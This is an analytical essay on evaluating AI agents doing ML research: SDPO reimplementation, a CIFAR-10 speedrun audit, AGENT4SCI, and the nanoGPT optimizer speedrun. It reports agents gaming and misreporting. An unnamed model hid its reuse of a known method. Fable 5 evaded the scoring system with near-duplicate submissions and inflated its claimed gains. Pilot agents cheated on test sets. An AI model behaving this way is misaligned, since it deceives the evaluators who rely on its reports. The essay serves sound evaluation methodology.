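An evaluator can separate a borrowed method's contribution from a claimed gain by running that method alone. Suppose the invented candidate combines a published technique with a new one. If the published technique alone scores 61.5, the new one has added only 0.5 points, or 5% of the reference gap. When the two techniques overlap, the gain credited to each can depend on which is added first, so it is worth running the new one alone as well.

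### Models that knew the answer

By the time Owen and Bye finished the write-up, newer models were available whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. These models showed signs of having memorised its details, so they only had to make the method work, not invent it.

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of all the models, using a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It did not disclose this, although it had searched for "SDPO" in its starting code. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. It then presented another change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score. Owen and Bye also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

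These tests help explain the low scores of the first two agents. The agents evidently had trouble with the implementation and experiments as well as with thinking of SDPO, because even a model that knew the method didn't match it. Astra's higher score also shows that evaluators need to check what a model already knows, because a relative score is the same whether the model remembered the method or invented it.

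### One paper and a few agent runs

InnovationEval provides good evidence that two leading agents, with a substantial budget, did not find a method comparable to SDPO, but only weak evidence about how often such agents would succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of failing three times in a row.

With only one reference paper, nobody can tell whether SDPO was an unusually difficult discovery. Researchers also rarely publish ideas that do not work, so the comparison is between an agent's attempt and a human project that had already succeeded. A fairer measure of human ability would include failed projects by researchers with the same budget. The average relative score for humans might then also be well below 100%.

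*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a separate experiment with a similar result. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the research questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results. A second model with different agent software failed in the same ways. These results make it less likely that SDPO or bad luck caused the poor result in InnovationEval, but the two experiments together cover only three human papers.

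Owen and Bye plan to repeat the evaluation with more papers. Several independent attempts per agent and paper would be just as useful, because they would show how much of the difference between, say, 15% and 2% is noise.

### What the CIFAR-10 audit removed

The CIFAR-10 speedrun, the image-classifier contest in which Fable 5 took the lead, shows how an audit can split a gain into its parts. In July 2026, evaluators gave Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 five attempts each, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Fable 5 started from the existing record of 1.978 seconds and improved on it. The evaluators then removed everything that broke the spirit of the contest and ran the remaining program 200 times.

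| What the timing allows | Training time | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine changes only | 1.828 seconds | 7.6% |
| Preparing the data before the clock starts | 1.766 seconds | 10.7% |
| Choosing a fast machine as well | 1.726 seconds | 12.7% |

About 60% of the largest saving is therefore real. It comes mainly from training on small images first and switching to full size later, so the early steps need less computation. Competitors in other image-classification speedruns already used this technique, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR-10 contest. Four of Fable 5's five attempts included some form of it, so the idea was not just luck in one attempt.

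Resubmitting code until it runs on a fast machine is a form of best-of-N selection. Some of the rented computers were slightly faster than others, and each new submission might run on a fast one. The scoring system tried to prevent this by pooling repeated trials of identical code. In one attempt, Fable 5 got around this by submitting trivially different copies, which it called "risk-free lottery tickets". Another attempt included about 60 rounds of this. Fable 5 also left the processor idle for 60 untimed seconds before a run, which let the processor recover from its power limit and saved about 9 milliseconds.

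Fable 5 often used these tricks after finishing what it considered its legitimate work, when an automatic message prompted it to keep improving. In its notes, it distinguished the tricks from its "genuine" speedups, but it apparently did not consider them cheating.

The evaluators removed hardware luck by fixing the machine type and averaging over many machines. The 200 reruns also removed much of the timing noise. Each program had only 4 to 16 trials during the contest, so the reruns made the standard error 3.5 to 7 times smaller, if trials are independent.

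In the final report of one attempt that did not find the small-image technique, Fable 5 claimed an improvement from about 12 seconds to 1.88 seconds, or 84%. The program it started from took about 2.17 seconds on the same timing system, so the measured improvement was 13%, and the evaluators concluded that almost all of that came from the choice of machine. Fable 5 also listed as its own several features that other people had already built into the starting program.

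Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the existing record, so the evaluators let them start from an older program. The models cut its running time by about 23%, mostly by shortening the training schedule. But the evaluators had lengthened that schedule to make sure the program reached the required 94% accuracy, so part of the gain came from removing extra training they had added.

### When the best run is the one that matters

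Best-of-N selection is reasonable when the goal is discovery, because a program that solves an unsolved problem is just as useful if 99 earlier attempts failed. Hübotter and colleagues test SDPO in this way on programming questions so hard that the original model has less than a 3% chance of solving them in 64 attempts. If the tests are thorough, a program that passes is correct and will pass again when rerun, so the failed attempts use compute but don't bias the result. The right comparison is the number of attempts needed for the same chance of success, and SDPO needed about a third as many as repeated sampling.

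Most machine-learning results are noisy scores, and no single run can prove that one is correct. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on AGENT4SCI, a set of 20 scientific benchmarks that range from predicting the properties of chemical mixtures to mapping dead trees. Each agent had 12 hours and eight H200 GPUs to improve on the best published model. For each benchmark, they highlight the agent with the largest gain, measured as a percentage of the published score. At least one agent beat the published score on every benchmark. They do not rank the agents by their averages, because long attempts vary too much.

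This approach suits the question of whether agents can improve a scientific model at all, since a better carbon forecast is useful whichever agent produced it. But the best agent's gain is a poor predictor of the next attempt's gain. The best gains average 13.2% across the 20 benchmarks, while the four agents' averages range from 4.4% to 10.4%. That difference comes partly from agents' real strengths on particular tasks and partly from luck.

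A gain on every benchmark is also weaker evidence than it seems. If all four agents produced models exactly as good as the published one, each would beat it by chance about half the time, and at least one of the four would do so 94% of the time. In more than a quarter of such experiments, all 20 benchmarks would show a gain. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 alone are much more convincing, because it improved 18 of the 20 benchmarks, which would happen by chance only about once in 5,000 experiments.

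Zhong and colleagues protect their scores against the selection of favourable results within an attempt. In a pilot study, agents worked with the original code and data, and they gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks. Some reported results on a favourable part of the test set, and others used test data to choose a model. In the main study, agents saw only training and validation data, and a separate agent scored their finished models on a hidden test set. A third agent looked for cheating and found none. The agents still spent hours tuning seeds, but a lucky validation score could no longer inflate the test score.

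A confirmation run is still needed after the hidden test, because choosing the best of four agents by their test scores is another round of selection. The hidden test also doesn't show whether the same training recipe would work as well a second time, although 12 of the benchmarks partly address this by averaging over several seeds or subsets of the data. One fresh run would probably be enough to confirm the largest gain, a 64.4% reduction in error on the power-grid benchmark PFDelta, but the smallest, 1.1% on the protein benchmark ProteinGym, would need several.

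A confirmed gain may not come from a new idea. Zhong and colleagues attribute almost all the improvements to familiar engineering, such as tuning the learning rate or using a larger model. The agents often presented these techniques as creative. Claude Code, for example, repeatedly treated a standard way of lowering the learning rate during training as a breakthrough. A team that wants a better scientific model can ignore whether the method is new, but a claim that agents can do original research depends on it.

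## A full example: the nanoGPT optimizer speedrun

In August 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI models, gave 18 language models the same research task. Each had to find a way to train a small model, with 124 million parameters, to a validation loss (prediction error on unseen text) of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. They could change only the optimizer, the rule that uses the small model's errors to update its weights, and related settings such as the learning rate.

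In each of the experiment's 153 attempts, an agent worked alone on eight H200 graphics processors, without internet access, for up to 8.7 days. The agents knew that a better method existed but not what it was. The best attempt, by Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, and Prime Intellect reports that this closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record of 2,600.

### Recomputing the 81.7%

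The 81.7% is the share of the record's step savings that the result achieves, 564 steps out of 690. It would be 80% if measured on the logarithm of steps and 78% if measured on speed. The choice of scale matters little here because the record takes only 21% fewer steps than the baseline.

The contest has no time limit, so an optimizer can win with fewer steps even if each step takes much longer. The 81.7% therefore doesn't measure how much computing time Fable 5's method would save.

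### Two baselines and several records

The baseline is a carefully tuned version of Muon, an optimizer that came out of the original speedrun. The public leaderboard accepts it at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's test. The agents had to pass that test too, so 3,290 is the fairer baseline.

Prime Intellect describes its test as close to the contest's statistical rule, so a stricter threshold probably explains only part of the 40 extra steps. Chance in the new runs, different hardware or the step counts Prime Intellect tried could explain the rest.

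The human record is less certain than the baseline. It comes from an entry proposed in a pull request that the contest's organisers had not yet accepted, and the eight-run test may be harder for it to pass as well. Hu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Response-and-Memory Model for Muon Optimization*, give the standing record in July 2026 as 2,690 steps and report 2,635 for their own optimizer. The table shows how the choice of endpoints affects Fable 5 and Kimi K2.7, which needed 3,240 steps, the most of any model that beat the baseline.

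| Baseline | Human reference | R for Fable 5 | R for Kimi K2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,290 | 2,600 (as published) | 81.7% | 7.2% |
| 3,250 (leaderboard) | 2,600 | 80.6% | 1.5% |
| 3,290 | 2,640 (hypothetical: 40 more steps) | 86.8% | 7.7% |
| 3,290 | 2,690 (July record) | 94.0% | 8.3% |

As the derivatives of R predict, changing the baseline affects the weakest candidate's score most, and changing the reference affects the strongest candidate's score most. The reference of 2,600 therefore matters more for judging how close Fable 5 came to the best human work, while the baseline of 3,290 matters more for judging whether Kimi K2.7 achieved anything.

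Reruns of a record from the main speedrun, which measures training time instead of steps, suggest that records can look weaker when someone repeats them. *modded nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, requires enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that a record's average loss is no higher than 3.28. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) reports ten reruns of the record program on H200 processors, with an average loss of 3.27941 and a standard deviation of 0.00145. That average is only 1.3 standard errors below 3.28, so these ten runs alone would not have met the rule. The reruns used different hardware from the official runs, which may explain part of the shortfall.

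### Eight runs below 3.27859

To claim a result in the August experiment, an agent runs a script that trains its recipe (the optimizer and all its settings) eight times, on seeds the agent cannot change. The script saves the source code and all eight losses. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, accepts the claim if their average is below 3.27859. Prime Intellect says this threshold leaves about a one in a thousand chance of passing by luck alone.

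Those figures imply a value for the run-to-run noise:

1. A normally distributed average has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling at least 3.09 standard errors below its true value.
2. The margin is 3.28 − 3.27859, or 0.00141, so the standard error is 0.00141/3.09, or about 0.00046.
3. With eight runs, the standard deviation is 0.00046 × √8, or about 0.0013.

The ten reruns of the main speedrun's record gave a similar figure, 0.00145, and ten runs are too few to show whether the two figures really differ. If the true figure here were 0.00145, the false-pass rate would be about three in a thousand.

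The one-in-a-thousand rate applies to a single claim for a recipe whose true average loss is exactly 3.28. An agent that made 100 independent claims for such recipes would have about a 10% chance of at least one false pass. Fable 5's best attempt included 811 experiments, although many were probably quick trials rather than full eight-run claims.

Retrying also helps valid recipes that are close to the limit. A recipe with a true average of 3.279 passes about one time in five, so an agent that keeps retrying will eventually get it accepted, while an agent that stops after one failure has to add steps. The final step count therefore depends partly on how many times an agent is willing to retry.

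Because the seeds are fixed, repeated claims are not independent. If the eight seeds happen to suit one recipe, they probably suit similar recipes too. This makes 100 similar claims less likely to produce a false improvement than 100 independent ones, but one lucky set of seeds could help a whole series of claims. An agent that sees the eight losses can also tune its recipe to those seeds, deliberately or not. Eight runs on fresh seeds for each model's final recipe would remove this doubt. A training run takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *the era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026), a talk by the researcher who led the experiment, so the check would take less than three hours per model.

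*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) evaluates agents on the same contest with a looser test. Each training run stops when the loss first reaches 3.28, and the final score is the average number of steps over two seeds that the agent did not use during its search. Using new seeds prevents tuning to the test seeds, but two runs leave much more noise than eight, and there is no safety margin below 3.28.

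In the main speedrun, shortening the record program by 2.1%, from 1,440 steps to 1,410, raised its average loss by 0.00375. If the same percentage cut has about the same effect on loss here, the full margin of 0.00141 corresponds to about 0.8% of the steps. That is 21 steps for Fable 5's recipe, or 3 percentage points of R. Luck in the acceptance test therefore cannot explain much of Fable 5's 564-step gain, but it could explain up to half of Kimi K2.7's 50-step gain.

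Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs because agents in its earlier experiments had exploited a flexible one. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May a log of the best results listed a 2,950-step recipe with 31 runs and a margin of 0.00439. If this margin is how far the average loss fell below 3.28, multiplied by the square root of the number of runs (which gives 0.004 at the August threshold), the recipe's average loss was 3.2792. A recipe with that true average would pass the August test only about 9% of the time. Using 31 runs is legitimate if the agent chooses that number beforehand, but not if it keeps adding runs until the result passes.

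### Comparing recipes on the same seed

Before making a claim, an agent has to decide which changes to keep, and noise makes this difficult. Suppose a change lowers the true loss by 0.001, which is equivalent to about 15 steps. If the agent trains the old and new recipes once each on different seeds, the worse recipe will get the lower loss 29% of the time. This falls to 17% with three runs of each and 6% with eight.

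Many of the agents found a method that needed less compute. Prime Intellect had given them an estimate of the training noise, but it was slightly too high. In 62 of about 100 attempts, the agent measured the noise itself. In 42, it also discovered that rerunning the same recipe on the same seed changes the loss slightly, because of variation in GPU arithmetic. The instructions had deliberately left this out. This same-seed noise is much smaller than the variation between seeds.

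An agent that knows this can train both recipes on the same seed, so most of the seed's effect cancels in the difference between their results. Prime Intellect does not report how much noise remains between runs on the same seed. If that noise were a third of the total standard deviation, a single pair of runs would pick the wrong recipe 5% of the time, about as often as 16 runs on different seeds would.

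As in the grid-world experiment, sharing a seed helps only if the seed affects both recipes in the same way. That is plausible for a small change to the learning rate but less so for a new optimizer. Comparing the two recipes on one seed also cannot replace the eight-run test, because the target applies to the average over seeds.

The attempts in which agents measured the noise mostly ranked near the top. Prime Intellect sees this as part of a wider difference in how carefully the models experimented, since almost all of them found similar ideas. The weaker models rejected whole families of methods after one seed, or mistook their own bugs for evidence against an idea. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique this way. The stronger models tested borderline changes on three seeds, and ran eight only when their noise estimates justified it.

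They also retested old ideas whenever the rest of the recipe changed. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together, and one late retest saved 31 steps. This explanation fits the evidence, but a more capable model would probably also do better for other reasons, so the results do not show how much the measurements contributed.

### A valid record that may not be an improvement

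A recipe can reach the target in fewer steps than the previous record without being better. Suppose a new record is only five steps shorter than the old one. At the new step count, eight runs of the new recipe have an average validation loss of 3.2779 and eight runs of the old recipe average 3.2785, with a standard deviation of 0.0013 between runs.

Two tests of this record give very different p-values. If the new recipe's true average loss were 3.28, eight runs would average 3.2779 or less about twice in a million experiments. If the two recipes were equally good, the new one would show an advantage of 0.0006 or more 18% of the time. The record is therefore almost certainly valid, but the evidence that it is an improvement is weak. Neither p-value is the probability that the record is invalid or no better, because that probability also depends on how many submitted recipes are useless.

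The two results are compatible because the old recipe used more steps than it needed, as some public entries do. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) lists public entries with their average losses, including two at 3,250 steps that average 3.2778 and 3.2789. By the rough conversion above, the first could run for about 20 fewer steps and still match the second. Someone could therefore resubmit the first with five fewer steps and have a valid result without a new idea.

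At about 2,800 steps, five more steps of training lower the loss by roughly 0.0003, a quarter of the standard deviation between runs. Detecting a five-step improvement with 80% power would therefore take about 250 runs of each recipe, or five to seven days on one machine, so it is reasonable for the contest to require only a valid result. But a series of very small records is weak evidence of progress until someone compares the first and last recipes directly.

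### Ranking the models

Prime Intellect launched at least three attempts for most models, compared them after about 24 hours, and continued the most promising one. The table lists seven of the leading models from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* and adds their R after the first 24 hours. For Kimi K3, it gives the result from the better of two agent programs.

| Model | Days | Final steps | Final R | Steps after 24 hours | R after 24 hours |
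|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 8.7 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 3,010 | 40.6% |
| Opus 5 | 2.9 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 3,045 | 35.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.6 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3,125 | 23.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.0 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3,180 | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 3,160 | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3.4 | 3,058 | 33.6% | 3,100 | 27.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.0 | 3,105 | 26.8% | 3,120 | 24.6% |

Half of Fable 5's gain came after the first day. It led Opus 5 by 35 steps after 24 hours and by 194 at the end, but Opus 5 stopped after 2.9 days. Further down, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro fell from third of these seven after 24 hours to sixth at the end, while Opus 4.8 rose from last to fourth.

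Two attempts by the same model with the same software typically end up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. If the results are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 48 steps, and the best of three attempts would beat the model's average by about 41 steps, or 6 percentage points of R. Taking the best attempt raises all the models' scores by about the same amount if they have the same number of attempts and similar noise, so it inflates the scores more than it distorts the ranking.

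Noise still makes close rankings uncertain. If two models were equally good, the difference between their best-of-three results would have a standard deviation of about 51 steps. The results would differ by at least 35 steps about half the time, so Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 after one day could easily be luck. The 230-step gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K2.7 is much harder to explain by luck. Kimi K3's final results with two different agent programs, 2,930 and 2,974 steps, differ by no more than two attempts with the same program often would.

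Prime Intellect acknowledges the variance and concludes only that the models fall into distinct tiers, which the results support. Fable 5 and Opus 5 lead when the models' best attempts are compared at equal time, number of experiments or number of output tokens. The exact ranking within the middle tier means little. Prime Intellect continued only the best start, so the results don't show what Fable 5 would typically achieve in nine days, and 81.7% is probably above its average.

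### The May experiment, with human entries in view

Prime Intellect's May experiment ran two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.7, for about two weeks. Opus got the step count down to 2,930 and GPT-5.5 got it down to 2,950, when the human record was 2,990. With the contest's original 3,500-step Muon recipe as the baseline, R is 570/510 for Opus, or 112%. This isn't comparable to Fable 5's 81.7%, because the two percentages measure different things.

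In May the agents could read the human entries while they worked. After Prime Intellect restarted Opus, it found one important technique, Contra-Muon, in a public pull request. The human record had overtaken both agents before the final stage, so they started again from the latest public methods. The 2,930-step record therefore includes much of the human progress that the 112% is measured against. The agents' contribution was closer to the last 60 steps of the reduction. Prime Intellect's staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or redirect the search. When the agents had to use only new ideas, they could not improve on the baseline.

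GPT-5.5 took part in both experiments, so its results can be compared more directly. On the August scale, its 2,950 steps in May give an R of 49%. Working offline in August, it reached only 3,234 steps, or 8.1%. The two results differ in more than internet access. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment*, the archive of the May results, contains 8,224 training runs by GPT-5.5, while its best August attempt consisted of 185 experiments in 1.1 days. The May result also counts the step at which the loss reached the target, even though the learning-rate schedule was set to continue past that step.

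Even without internet access, a model can draw on what it learned in training. METR warns in an April 2026 note on the main speedrun that this may include relevant ideas from published code and papers. Starting an agent from the latest record addresses the most direct form of this problem, but indirect knowledge is harder to rule out. The August results are consistent with this warning, since Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any attempt, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. Models with later training data may have had an advantage because they could have seen more of those papers.

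In his July talk, Bakouch proposed testing models at three levels of access: no outside information, research papers only, and everything including the latest human records. He also called for several seeds and the same conditions for every model. Comparing GPT-5.5's scores at the three levels, with the same number of experiments at each, would show how much of the rise from 8% to 49% came from reading other people's work.
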